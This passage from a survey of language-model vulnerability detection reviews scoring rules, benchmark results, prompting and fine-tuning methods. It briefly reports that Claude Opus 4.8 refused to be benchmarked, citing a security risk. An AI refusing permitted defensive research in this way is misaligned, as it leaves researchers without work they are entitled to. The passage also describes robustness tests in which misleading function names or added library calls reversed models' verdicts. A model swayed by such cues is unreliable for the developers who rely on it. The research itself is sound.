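| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.9% | 92.4% | 49.6% | −85.5 |

A developer using DeepSeek-R1 would have to review almost every function, and one using GPT-4.1-mini would seldom get a warning. On balanced data, accuracy and bias together determine all the other scores. Recall, for example, is accuracy plus half the bias. For patched pairs, the bias is P-V minus P-B, so GPT-4's bias is +30. A bias of zero doesn't show that a detector is better than guessing, since flipping a coin also has zero bias.

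### What counts as finding the flaw

So far a detector has earned credit for the word "vulnerable" whatever flaw it had in mind. Models now usually explain their verdicts, so researchers can ask for more. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ChainVul*, sort the rules in use into four levels of strictness, and show with a function from a C mail program how the looser ones go wrong. This is a simplified version:

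```c
info = ctx->data;
messages = new_array(length);     /* returns NULL if length is 0 */
store(messages[i], info->group);
```

If `length` is zero, `messages` is a null pointer and the last line crashes. The developer's fix checks `messages` before using it. Suppose a model misses this bug and instead reports that `ctx->data` might be null, so that reading `info->group` would crash. That is a separate problem, which the fix doesn't address.

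| Rule | A report counts if it | The mistaken report |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Reports some flaw | Accepted |
| Location | Points to the right function or line | Accepted, because the last line uses both pointers |
| Category | Names the right CWE | Accepted, because both are null pointer dereferences (CWE-476) |
| Reasoning | Explains the flaw that the fix removed | Rejected |

A rule at the fourth level can also be too strict. One analyst may trace the null pointer forwards from where it arises and another may trace it backwards from the crash, so a rule that requires one particular chain of steps would fail one of them. Sun and colleagues therefore check reports only for the statements and conditions essential to the flaw.

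Detectors often reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the vulnerable and fixed versions of code from 114 CVEs, and found that 30.3% of the correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function whose flaw was an out-of-bounds read in a call to `strncpy`. But it attributed the flaw to a later `sprintf` and described the `strncpy` as good practice, so a developer who followed the report would have left the bug in place. Lu and colleagues count such an answer as a miss. They used GPT-5 to compare each explanation with the true cause, and its judgements matched those of human experts about 95% of the time on a sample of 400. Root-cause scores therefore include some grading error that plain yes/no scores don't have.

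At the intermediate levels, many researchers treat the lines that a fix changed as the "right place", but the dangerous statement is often elsewhere. Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026), in *SBVUL*, marked the statements that an attacker would exploit in 200 vulnerable PrimeVul functions and found that the fixes had changed only 37% of those statements. Developers often add a check before a dangerous statement and leave the statement itself unchanged. In the `get_value` example, the fix edits the `if` line, but the illegal read happens on the next line, so a detector that correctly points to the read is marked wrong.

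Zibaeirad and Vieira give partial credit for CWE numbers that don't match the label exactly, based on how many steps separate the two in the CWE hierarchy. If the label is out-of-bounds write (CWE-787), an answer of CWE-119, its parent class, is one step away and too general. Confusing CWE-121 with CWE-122, which are both variants of CWE-787, is an error of two steps. An answer can be close in the hierarchy and still point a developer to the wrong cause.

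The fixed half of a pair is harder to score, because fixed code may contain another flaw, or something a model can plausibly call one. Pinzger and colleagues scored the same system, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in two ways. It got 42.0% of pairs right when any confirmed finding on the fixed version counted as a false alarm. It got 75.5% right under the lenient mode from *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025), which requires a correct explanation for the vulnerable version but counts a flag on the fixed version as an error only if it describes the original flaw. The older paper's strict mode also gives the model feedback when it flags fixed code for an unrelated reason, so that a more conspicuous flaw elsewhere in the function doesn't hide the model's judgment of the original one.

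*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) also ignores unrelated findings on the fixed version. This is fair to a detector that has found a second, real flaw, but the score then leaves out how many false warnings a developer would have to read. Paired accuracy means little unless the reader knows the scoring rule, as the 33-point gap for a single system shows.

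### Answers that are neither yes nor no

Language models don't always answer the question. Sultana and colleagues asked for "Yes" or "No", but got long explanations from some models and had to write search patterns to pull out the verdicts. Some replies in the prompted runs still came out as "None". Other models decline to commit themselves. Researchers treat these cases in at least three ways:

- **As errors.** Zibaeirad and Vieira do this, and publish coverage, the share of questions that got a verdict, next to accuracy.
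- **As missing data.** *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) leaves out 18 of 1,004 responses that lacked a structured explanation.
- **As "safe".** The SBVUL system can mark a suspicious statement "uncertain", and Pinzger and colleagues flag a function only if at least one finding is confirmed.

How missing verdicts are scored hardly matters when only 18 of 1,004 responses lack one, but it matters a great deal for Qwen3-4B, which gave a verdict on only 37% of the older kernel questions. Zibaeirad and Vieira count missing verdicts as errors and report 14% accuracy. Excluding the unanswered questions would raise that to about 39%. On a balanced test, a model that never answered would score 0% if missing verdicts counted as errors and 50% if they counted as "not vulnerable". When accuracy jumps after fine-tuning, part of the gain may therefore come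 from the model learning to reply in the expected format. Comparing coverage, the share of questions that get a verdict, before and after fine-tuning would show this.

### Scoring a fix

Researchers who ask models to repair code usually compare the result with the developer's own fix. CodeBLEU, the best-known score for this, combines the overlap in short runs of text with similarities in syntax and in how data moves between variables. It runs from 0 to 1. Consider this rewrite of the body of `get_value`:

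```c
    if (index < 0 || index >= len)
        return -1;
    return array[index];
```

It removes the flaw completely. Yet the original vulnerable function is closer to the developer's text, because it lacks only one condition.

In *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026) submitted 203 vulnerable functions from Big-Vul unchanged, as if each were its own fix. These copies averaged 0.775 on CodeBLEU, a similarity score, while the three models tested, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, scored between 0.46 and 0.68. Most of a correct fix is code that was already there, so an unchanged copy can score higher than a model's attempted fix. Different similarity scores can also vary widely for the same set of fixes. Sultana and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama scored 0.85 on CodeBERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the code,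 but 0.19 on CodeBLEU.

Checking whether a fix compiles is also an unreliable way to score it. When Nepal and colleagues re-checked identical patches under the 1989 rules for C, the share that compiled rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.7. Feeding compiler errors back to a 1.3-billion-parameter model for three rounds raised its compile rate from 3.9% to 9.4%, but some of the newly compiling outputs had replaced the function with an empty declaration. Their own metric, diff_F1, compares only the edited lines, so an unchanged copy scores zero. However, a function whose body only returns 0 still averages 0.22, about the same as the largest model's real attempts (0.21), and they recommend diff_F1 only as a first filter that takes little computation.

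A direct test is to attack the repaired program. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) runs proof-of-vulnerability tests, which are inputs known to trigger the flaw, and ranks their results above similarity scores. Such tests take a lot of work to build. According to *Two Views, One Fix* (2026), no published C/C++ repair benchmark has them at the scale of Big-Vul or PrimeVul, so similarity scores remain standard for large studies. The number of patches that pass the tests is only an upper bound on the number of correct repairs, because a patch can block the known exploit and leave the flaw open to a different one.

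## How general and code-specialised models do without extra training

The simplest way to use a language model as a detector is to show it some code and ask whether the code is vulnerable. In 2023 and 2024, models prompted this way were often little better than chance at distinguishing vulnerable code from its fixed version. The leading models of early 2026 are clearly better. On one balanced test, they found 74% to 92% of the flaws, but they also flagged 15% to 46% of the safe code.

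### Unstable answers and wrong reasons

Prompting had looked promising in the comparison that Gao and colleagues published in November 2023. A month later, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, came to a gloomier conclusion. Their benchmark, SecLLMHolmes, has 228 pieces of C and Python code:

- 48 handwritten programs, which form 24 patched pairs across eight common CWE types;
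- 30 real programs, the vulnerable and fixed versions of 15 CVEs that became public after the models' training data ended;
- 150 copies of the handwritten programs with small edits.

They tested eight chat models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two versions of Google's PaLM 2 and three sizes of CodeLlama. Each question named one CWE type to look for, which is easier than deciding whether the code has any flaw. They also wrote a correct explanation for every program and automatically compared the models' explanations with it.

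One handwritten program shows most of the problems they found. It prepares text for a web page by replacing special characters with longer codes. This is a simplified version:

```c
char *out = malloc(4 * 32 + 1);      /* 129 bytes */
if (strlen(in) >= 32) exit(1);
/* copy in to out, writing each '&' as "&amp;" */
```

The programmer assumed that no character would expand to more than four characters, but `&` becomes `&amp;`, which has five. An input of 31 ampersands needs 155 bytes and overflows the buffer.

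Ullah and colleagues asked the code version of PaLM 2 the same question about this program ten times. It labelled the code vulnerable nine times and safe once. In one of the nine correct answers, it attributed the flaw to a missing length check, although the code contains that check. The general version of PaLM 2 changed its verdict from vulnerable to safe when they added blank space. GPT-4 flagged a harmless call to `strcat` that they had added, and it labelled the program safe when they added `strncat`, which is generally considered safer.

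Some of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At the recommended value of 0.2, each of the five best models changed its answer to at least one question over ten runs. At a temperature of zero, three of the five became consistent, but GPT-4 and the general PaLM 2 still varied.

Function names also influenced the verdicts. When Ullah and colleagues renamed unsafe functions `non_vulnerable`, the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama went from right to wrong on 9 of 12 programs. Such edits and added library calls made GPT-4 wrong in 17% of cases and PaLM 2 in 26%. With the plainest prompt, none of 84 trivial edits, such as extra spaces or comments, turned a correct CodeLlama answer into a wrong one. But in the repeated runs with that prompt, CodeLlama had called all four programs vulnerable every time, including the two fixed ones, so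 its answers may have stayed the same because it was ignoring the code.

The models' explanations did not always match their verdicts. PaLM 2 correctly observed that one function filtered out semicolons but not the other characters an attacker could use to inject a command, then concluded that the function was safe. On the real CVEs, every model gave several wrong answers, and many flagged the fixed code as vulnerable.

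### From "is it vulnerable?" to "where is the flaw?"

A model may correctly say that code is vulnerable without being able to locate the vulnerability. *VulDetectBench* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests this with five tasks that require increasingly precise answers about C and C++ code. It covers 17 models, most of them open models with 6 to 70 billion parameters.

| Task | Test items | Best score | Best model |
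|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the code is vulnerable | 1,000 | 85% | Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 |
| Choose the CWE type from five options | 500 | 93% | GPT-4 |
| Name the variables and function calls involved | 100 | 30% | Mixtral 8x22B |
| Quote the lines that cause the flaw | 100 | 28% | ERNIE 4.0 |
| Quote the lines where it is triggered | 100 | 22% | ERNIE 4.0 |

The scores for the last two tasks measure how much the quoted lines overlap with the correct ones. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored zero on both.

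GPT-4 did better at choosing the type of flaw (93%) than at detecting whether there was one (71%), even though the first task seems to require the second. The type question was multiple choice, and its five options included two unrelated CWE types and "no vulnerability", so a model could score well by elimination. Choosing a broader type from the same branch of the CWE hierarchy also earned half a point.

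The yes/no scores probably overstate the models' ability too. Liu and colleagues took much of the vulnerable code from Juliet and other public test collections, and some of the safe code from Devign and Big-Vul. Artificial flaws are easier to spot, and differences in style between the two sources could reveal which code is vulnerable.

### Detection rates without safe code

*Large language models for vulnerability detection* (Kouliaridis, Karopoulos and Kambourakis, 2026) compared eleven models on code from Android apps, smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and internet-connected devices. To limit computing costs, it tested only two of them, Qwen2.5-Coder and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, on all four of its datasets.

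| Dataset | Samples | Flagged by Qwen | Flagged by Llama | Right type named by Qwen | Right type named by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVDAndro (Android) | 13,750 | 20% | 35% | 23% | 22% |
| Vulcorpus (Android) | 100 | 100% | 100% | 57% | 57% |
| IR-Fuzz (smart contracts) | 4,285 | 97% | 99% | 56% | 86% |
| IoTvulCode (connected devices) | 66,699 | 67% | 95% | 24% | 17% |

The first two percentages are recall, and Kouliaridis and colleagues give no false-positive rate. IoTvulCode also contains 480,000 functions labelled safe, and testing on them would have shown whether Llama reached 95% by recognising vulnerabilities or by labelling most code vulnerable. The scores for identifying the vulnerability type are much lower, but they are more informative because a model can't achieve them by always giving the same answer.

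The low scores on LVDAndro are weak evidence of how well the models find vulnerabilities. Its samples are usually less than one line long, which Kouliaridis and colleagues think is too short to judge. Static analysers labelled both LVDAndro and IoTvulCode, so some apparent misses may be cases where the model was right and the analyser was wrong.

The other nine models, all older, were tested only on the 100 Vulcorpus samples. They flagged between 30 (Llama 2) and 81 (Code Llama), with GPT-4 at 67, while two static analysers found 12 and 29. Kouliaridis and colleagues also checked whether each model suggested a valid fix for the 90 samples where this was possible. GPT-4 suggested valid fixes for 83 and Code Llama for only 44, so Code Llama probably flagged many samples without identifying the problem. The paper came out in July 2026, but none of the eleven models is newer than December 2024.

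### False alarms in small and frontier models

Models look less capable on tests that include safe code. *Guessing As A Service* (Panebianco, Isgrò and colleagues, February 2025) examined which detectors a small company could afford. It tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compressed to run on cheap hardware, and GPT-4o mini, then OpenAI's cheapest model. The test set contained 31,326 functions from Big-Vul, 6,684 of them labelled vulnerable. Each prompt listed the possible CWE types and asked for a yes or no.

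| Model | Precision | Recall | Safe code correctly cleared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.71 | 39% | 0.36 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 0.46 | 0.14 | 96% | 0.22 |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 0.38 | 0.56 | 75% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.30 | 0.59 | 63% | 0.40 |
| Flagging everything | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.35 |

Llama's F1 is almost the same as it would get by flagging every function, and Mistral's is lower because it rarely flags anything. CodeQwen and GPT-4o mini do better than guessing, but not by enough to be useful. On the full Big-Vul dataset, where vulnerable functions are much rarer than in this test set, CodeQwen's precision would drop from 0.38 to about 0.10. Big-Vul also has many wrong labels, which limit how well any model can score on this test.

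Panebianco and colleagues also tested PDBERT, a detector that its developers had fine-tuned. It reached a precision of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.58 on the same functions. On a small set of obvious flaws that Panebianco's team compiled, it classified every sample as safe.

Much larger models do better. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading commercial models on 150 functions in C, Java and Python, 78 of them vulnerable. A model got credit for a vulnerable function only if it flagged the function and named the exact CWE type. All five authors work at SuperIntel, which makes security-specific models, and they argue that security needs such models. The last row shows their own model, which was trained further from an open model with 80 billion parameters.

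| Model | Vulnerable functions found (of 78) | Safe functions flagged (of 72) | False-positive rate | Decision bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 | 15% | −3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 | 28% | +18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 24 | 33% | +8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 | 36% | +27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 | 43% | +35 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 33 | 46% | +36 |
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 66 | 7 | 10% | −6 |

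Every commercial model except Codex leans towards calling code vulnerable. The tendency is strongest on C code, where four of the six found at least 95% of the flaws, but at most 58% of their flags were correct. Dahiya and colleagues suspect that security training data contain too many vulnerable examples. Pointer arithmetic and manual memory management, both common in C, seem to be enough to trigger a warning.

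The ranking overstates the case for a specialised model. SuperIntel's model raised four fewer false alarms than Codex and found two more flaws, but a difference that size could be chance in such a small test. GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning switched off, so its score understates what it can do. The abstract also makes the commercial models look worse than the data does. It gives their false-positive rates as 10% to 50%, but the measured range is 15% to 46%. For a separate test on running web applications, it says unaided models found 4% to 8% of the flaws, but the per-application counts for Anthropic's Claude Code add up to 17 of 118, or 14%.

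None of these detectors would work well on ordinary code. If 3% of functions are vulnerable, as in PrimeVul, and the error rates stay the same, about one in seven of the functions Codex flags would be vulnerable, and about one in five for SuperIntel's model.

According to a Berlin University Alliance summary, a workshop paper from the ARES 2026 security conference also found many false positives in tests of 2026 models. Claude Opus 4.6 detected about 63% of the vulnerabilities, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Codex with GPT-5.4 and the open-weight MiniMax M2.5 each detected about 48%. Repeated runs gave different results, as Ullah and colleagues had found with much older models.

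Both tests used models that were recent in the first half of 2026, but newer versions soon followed. Dahiya and colleagues tried to include Claude Opus 4.8, but it refused, citing a security risk. The newest model with a function-level score is Claude Opus 5.5, which Pinzger and colleagues tested on PrimeVul code as part of a larger system. Under strict scoring, the system correctly judged about three times the share of pairs of vulnerable code and its fix that GPT-4 did in 2024, though on a different sample, so models have improved at telling the two apart.

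### Whether code specialisation helps

A model with extra training on source code might be expected to find more flaws. The results of prompting alone point both ways.

| Source | Comparison | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | CodeLlama against Llama 2, at 7 and 13 billion parameters | General model, at both sizes |
| Ullah and colleagues | Code and general versions of PaLM 2 | Code version with the plainest prompt (26 of 48 against 22), general version with its best prompt (37 against 31) |
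| Kouliaridis and colleagues | Code Llama 7B against Llama 2 70B, on 100 vulnerable samples | Code model (81 flagged against 30) |
| Panebianco and colleagues | CodeQwen against Llama 3.1, Mistral and GPT-4o mini | Code model |

A large part of the disagreement comes from how readily CodeLlama answers "vulnerable". That habit is rewarded on Vulcorpus, where every sample is vulnerable, and punished on VulDetectBench, where many are safe. Liu and colleagues' accuracy and F1 scores are enough to work out how many safe programs each model cleared, because

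F1 = 2TP / (N + TP − TN)

where N is the 1,000 programs in the test. The 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama had an accuracy of 36.4% and an F1 of 53.4%, which is possible only if it didn't clear a single safe program. Llama 2 at the same size cleared about 12, so it was hardly better. At 13 billion parameters, the gap was real: Llama 2 cleared about 290 and CodeLlama about 110.

Code training can also make a model worse at answering in the required form, so it may lose points even if it understands code well. Panebianco and colleagues planned to test StarCoder 2, another code model, but dropped it because they couldn't get reliably structured answers from it. The code version of PaLM 2 declined to answer 12 of the 48 handwritten questions when the prompt contained worked examples.

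In most comparisons, the models also differ in more than their training data. Llama 2 70B has ten times as many parameters as Code Llama 7B, and CodeQwen comes from a different company than the three models it beat. Codex 5.3 did much better than GPT-5.4 in Dahiya and colleagues' test, but only Codex 5.3 was allowed to reason. The cleanest evidence comes from pairs of models of the same family and size, such as Liu and colleagues' two pairs and the five that Sultana and colleagues compared before and after fine-tuning.

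Wider surveys find little difference between general and code-specialised models. *VuLLMBench*, the framework behind *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), covers 22 models on the OWASP Benchmark, a suite of small test cases for web security tools. General models such as GPT-4o and code models such as CodeGemma had high recall but low precision. In their Lund University master's thesis, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Pykälistö and Müller-Uri found that CodeLlama 7B did best, ahead of far larger cloud models. But its F1 was only 0.12, and they concluded that their own methods were at fault, so the ranking is not evidence that code specialisation helps.

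### Prompt wording, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning

Small changes in a prompt can reverse a model's verdict. When Ullah and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the ampersand program at temperature zero, it missed the flaw in all ten runs with the plain question. It found the flaw in eight of ten runs when told it was a "helpful assistant", and in two of ten when told it was a "security expert".

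They tried 17 prompts on the 48 handwritten programs. The table shows how many verdicts were correct for six of the prompts. Giving the same answer for every program would get 24 right.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | CodeLlama 34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 27 | 26 | 29 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 34 | 27 | 25 |
| Four set steps, in the role of a security expert | 41 | 33 | 20 |
| Definition of the CWE type | 38 | 26 | 25 |
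| Worked example and its fix | 36 | 30 | 27 |
| Four set steps and worked examples | 43 | 31 | 24 |

The four steps copy how human reviewers work. The model describes the code, lists the parts that could be dangerous, examines each one and then decides. Writing these steps out helps because a model produces its answer one word at a time, and each new word can build on the earlier ones. One program uses the result of `fopen` without checking it, although `fopen` returns a null pointer if the file is missing. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 reported no problem. When it followed the four steps, it listed the `fopen` call as a risk, identified the missing check and reported the flaw.

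CodeLlama gained nothing from this. Its best result with any prompt was 31 correct answers, which is about what chance would give: if every answer were a coin flip, the best of 17 prompts would be expected to get about 30 right. GPT-4's 43 is far above chance, though it is also the best of 17 attempts on the same programs.

Worked examples gave a statistically significant improvement over zero-shot prompts on the handwritten programs. Each example had the same CWE type as the program being tested, and the same people had written both. On the real CVEs, examples of the right type no longer helped, probably because the models couldn't transfer the pattern to unfamiliar code. The four steps did relatively better there, but not well enough for practical use. Zero-shot prompts also did better in VuLLMBench, while Pykälistö and Müller-Uri found no significant difference between the two methods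 they tried.

Retrieval looks up relevant material for each question and adds it to the prompt. Kouliaridis and colleagues gave Code Llama access to annotated samples, Android's security guidelines and CVE records. It then detected all 10 vulnerable software libraries, up from 3. The CVE records covered those same ten libraries, so the model only had to look up the answer.

More specific instructions seem to help newer models too. In the ARES study, focused prompts generally beat open-ended ones. Kouliaridis and colleagues gave two newer models a prompt listing ten types of flaw to look for, and they flagged all 100 Vulcorpus samples. The nine older models, which were asked only whether there were "any security issues", flagged an average of 53. The newer models may simply be better, and a list of possible flaws may also encourage a model to pick one. Without safe samples, the test can't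 show how many extra false alarms the longer prompt would cause.

Many recent models reason before answering by default. In Dahiya and colleagues' test, longer reasoning was not associated with fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) per function and flagged 43% of the safe code as vulnerable, while Codex 5.3 used under 600 and flagged 15%. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show how more or less reasoning would affect either one.

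## How a language model is fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities

Better prompts did not stop most models from flagging safe code. In fine-tuning, a training program measures the error in the model's answers and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. The result depends heavily on whether the team trains the model to output a probability or to write an answer, and on how much of the training code is vulnerable.

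### One training run

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, fine-tuned four Llama-family models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on functions like `get_value`, which is missing a check and labelled vulnerable. They used 80% of the functions for training, 10% for checking progress (the validation set) and 10% for the final test. They put every function in the same template, with an instruction, then the code, then the answer, which was "1" for vulnerable or "0" for safe.

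A tokeniser cuts this text into tokens. `get_value` comes to between 30 and 40 of them. The model processes the tokens and gives a probability p that the function is vulnerable. The training program then compares p with the label, using the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log(p) if the label is "vulnerable", or −log(1 − p) if it is "safe"

If the model gives `get_value` a 20% chance of being vulnerable, the loss is 1.61. At 90% it would be only 0.11. The program works out the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and moves every trainable parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

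new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

Optimisers such as AdamW also adjust the size of each step using recent gradients. Sultana and colleagues updated the parameters once for every eight functions and stopped after 800 or 1,000 updates, so their models trained on at most 8,000 functions, about a third of the balanced Big-Vul data.

A model that trains for too long starts to memorise its training functions, so teams score it on the validation set during training and keep the best version. In *Finetuning Large Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Shestov, Levichev and colleagues (2024) trained WizardCoder, a code model with 13 billion parameters, on Java functions for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The best version came from epoch 19.

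Memory and model design limit how long a function a model can process. CodeBERT accepts 512 tokens. Jiang and colleagues' Llama models could take more, but the team dropped every function above 1,024 tokens to save computing time. Excluding long functions removes vulnerable code disproportionately. In their Big-Vul sample, 12% of the functions with 512 to 1,024 tokens were vulnerable, compared with 4% of the shorter ones. Truncating a long function instead can make its label wrong, because the function stays labeled "vulnerable" even if the faulty line was cut.

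### A probability or a written answer

A language model normally ends by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A team can replace this last step with a small classification layer. In a model that represents each token as 4,096 numbers, the layer is a matrix V with 4,096 rows and two columns, one for "safe" and one for "vulnerable". *Leveraging Conditional Mutual Information to Improve Large Language Model Fine-Tuning For Classification* (2025) gives the usual recipe, which takes the vector h of the last token, because that vector can draw on all the code before it:

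(s₀, s₁) = hV

p = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₀) + exp(s₁))

If the classification layer scores a piece of code 0.3 for "safe" and 1.2 for "vulnerable", the model's estimated probability that the code is vulnerable is 0.71. The usual threshold for flagging code is 0.5, though a team can change it after training. The layer can't name or explain the flaw. *CLSGen* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning for classification often ruins a model's ability to write explanations, and trains a classification layer and a text output together to keep both abilities.

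The alternative is to keep the original output and train the model to write the verdict, which lets it include other details in its answer. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, used a template with a field for the result and, in half of their experiments, another for the reasoning. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities*, trained small models to write a report with the flaw's type, cause, severity and location, and a suggested fix.

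A team can still adjust the threshold for a written answer if it can read the token probabilities. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.06 and "0" a probability of 0.02, with the rest spread over other tokens. Then p = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this method with the answers "A" and "B". It finds that models can prefer one letter whatever it stands for, so it randomly swaps the letters' meanings.

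It is unclear whether a model detects flaws better with a classification layer or by writing its verdict as text. Shestov and colleagues trained the same model both ways and compared ROC AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random vulnerable function a higher probability of being vulnerable than a random safe one. The model scored 0.86 when trained only on the verdict and 0.75 when trained to write it. But the loss for the written version also counted every token of the Java code, so most of the training went into predicting code. Many teams now count only the answer tokens. In a medical yes/no task, *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) found that a classification layer raised one model's F1 from 0.06 to 0.82 and lowered that of four others by 0.01 to 0.13.

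### LoRA and quantised training

Updating every parameter takes a lot of memory, because the optimiser also stores two running averages for each parameter it trains. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method. Most of a model's parameters sit in large matrices, and LoRA freezes each matrix W and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + (α / r) × BA

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, and α is a fixed scaling factor. When a vector passes through, A compresses its 4,096 numbers into r numbers and B expands them into 4,096 again, which the model adds to the output of W. Only A and B change during training. At rank 8:

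- the full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 parameters;
- A and B together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

After training, a team can add BA to W permanently, so the detector runs as fast as the original model. The studies use similar settings:

| Study | Model sizes (billions of parameters) | Rank r | α | Learning rate | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sultana and colleagues (2026) | 6.7 to 22 | 8 | 16 | 0.0002 or 0.0003 | 800 or 1,000 updates |
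| Huang and colleagues (2026) | 6.7 to 8 | 8 | 32 | Software default | 3 epochs |
| Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) | 4, 8 and 32 | 16 | 32 | 0.0002 | 1 epoch |
| Jiang and colleagues (2024) | 7 and 8 | 16 | 32 | 0.0001 | 5 epochs |

Few teams test whether these values are good. Jiang and colleagues did so for Llama 3.1 and found that F1 rose with the rank up to 128, the highest they tried. With the rank fixed at 16, an α of 32 worked best.

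Quantised training, or QLoRA, saves more memory by storing each frozen parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, while A and B stay in higher precision. This cuts the storage for an 8-billion-parameter model from 16 GB to about 4 GB. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the usual scheme places most of them near zero, where most parameters lie. *Fast NF4 Dequantization Kernels for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) reports that QLoRA cuts the memory for fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 GB to under 48 GB. *QLoRA* (2023) found no loss of quality on general academic benchmarks. Sultana and colleagues trained in 4 bits on a single rented graphics processor with 40 GB of memory.

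### When one function in twenty is vulnerable

About 5% of the functions in MegaVul are vulnerable. A model can get a low loss on such data without learning anything about code. If it gives every function a 5% chance of being vulnerable, its average loss is 0.20, compared with 0.69 if it gives every function a 50% chance. But it then flags none of them, because no function crosses the 0.5 threshold. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on DiverseVul, where 4% of the shorter functions were vulnerable, the fine-tuned Llama 2 and CodeLlama found none of the flaws in those functions.

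Weighting the loss is one remedy. Suppose that, among functions that look alike to the model, a share q are vulnerable. If each vulnerable function counts w times, the average loss is proportional to

−wq log(p) − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With w = 1, the model's best output is p = q, the true share. When 5% of functions are vulnerable, there are 19 safe functions for each vulnerable one, so w = 19 balances the two kinds. The table shows how the output changes.

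| True share vulnerable (q) | Output with w = 1 | Output with w = 19 | Verdict at a 0.5 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.28 | Safe either way |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.68 | Changes from safe to vulnerable |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.93 | Changes from safe to vulnerable |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.97 | Vulnerable either way |

The output reaches 0.5 when q = 1 / (1 + w), so with w = 19 the weighted detector flags any function with more than a 5% chance of being vulnerable. By the rule in *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), this is the right threshold for a team that considers a missed flaw 19 times as bad as a false alarm, though few teams choose w for that reason.

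Resampling moves the threshold in the same way as weighting the loss. Oversampling repeats each vulnerable function, and 19 copies add as much to the loss as a weight of 19. Undersampling deletes safe functions until there are as many safe functions as vulnerable ones. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) shows how to undo the shift after training by correcting for the change in the ratio. Here, the correction is to divide the odds p / (1 − p) by 19.

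Sultana and colleagues balanced Big-Vul by undersampling, which discards about 95% of its safe functions. *Code Vulnerability Detection* (2024) cut DiverseVul from 330,000 functions to 37,000, then used only 1,000 of them for Llama and 3,000 for Gemma, counting the test functions. Oversampling keeps every function, but a model may memorise the repeated ones. Zibaeirad and Vieira repeated vulnerable functions 15 to 20 times for PrimeVul, MegaVul and a third skewed dataset.

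Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection*, compared remedies for class imbalance on nine datasets with two small models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Oversampling most often gave the best F1, and undersampling did worst. One dataset, from the telephone software Asterisk, had only 56 vulnerable functions, so undersampling left about 90 functions to train on, and both models then missed every flaw in the test set. Weighted losses raised recall and lowered precision, as lowering the classification threshold would. On one set of FFmpeg functions, weighting raised CodeBERT's recall from 36% to 73% and cut its precision from 92% to 34%.

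Focal loss multiplies each function's loss by (1 − pₜ)^γ, where pₜ is the probability the model gave the correct answer. With γ = 2, a function with pₜ = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss and one with pₜ = 0.2 keeps 64%, so the many easy functions count for less. Shestov and colleagues tried it on data with 34 safe functions for each vulnerable one. The best threshold for F1 rose from 0.09 with the ordinary loss to 0.29 at γ = 1 and 0.40 at γ = 5. They took this as a sign that the probabilities had become more accurate, which is doubtful because a detector with accurate probabilities gets its best F1 at a threshold of half that F1, or about 0.14 here.

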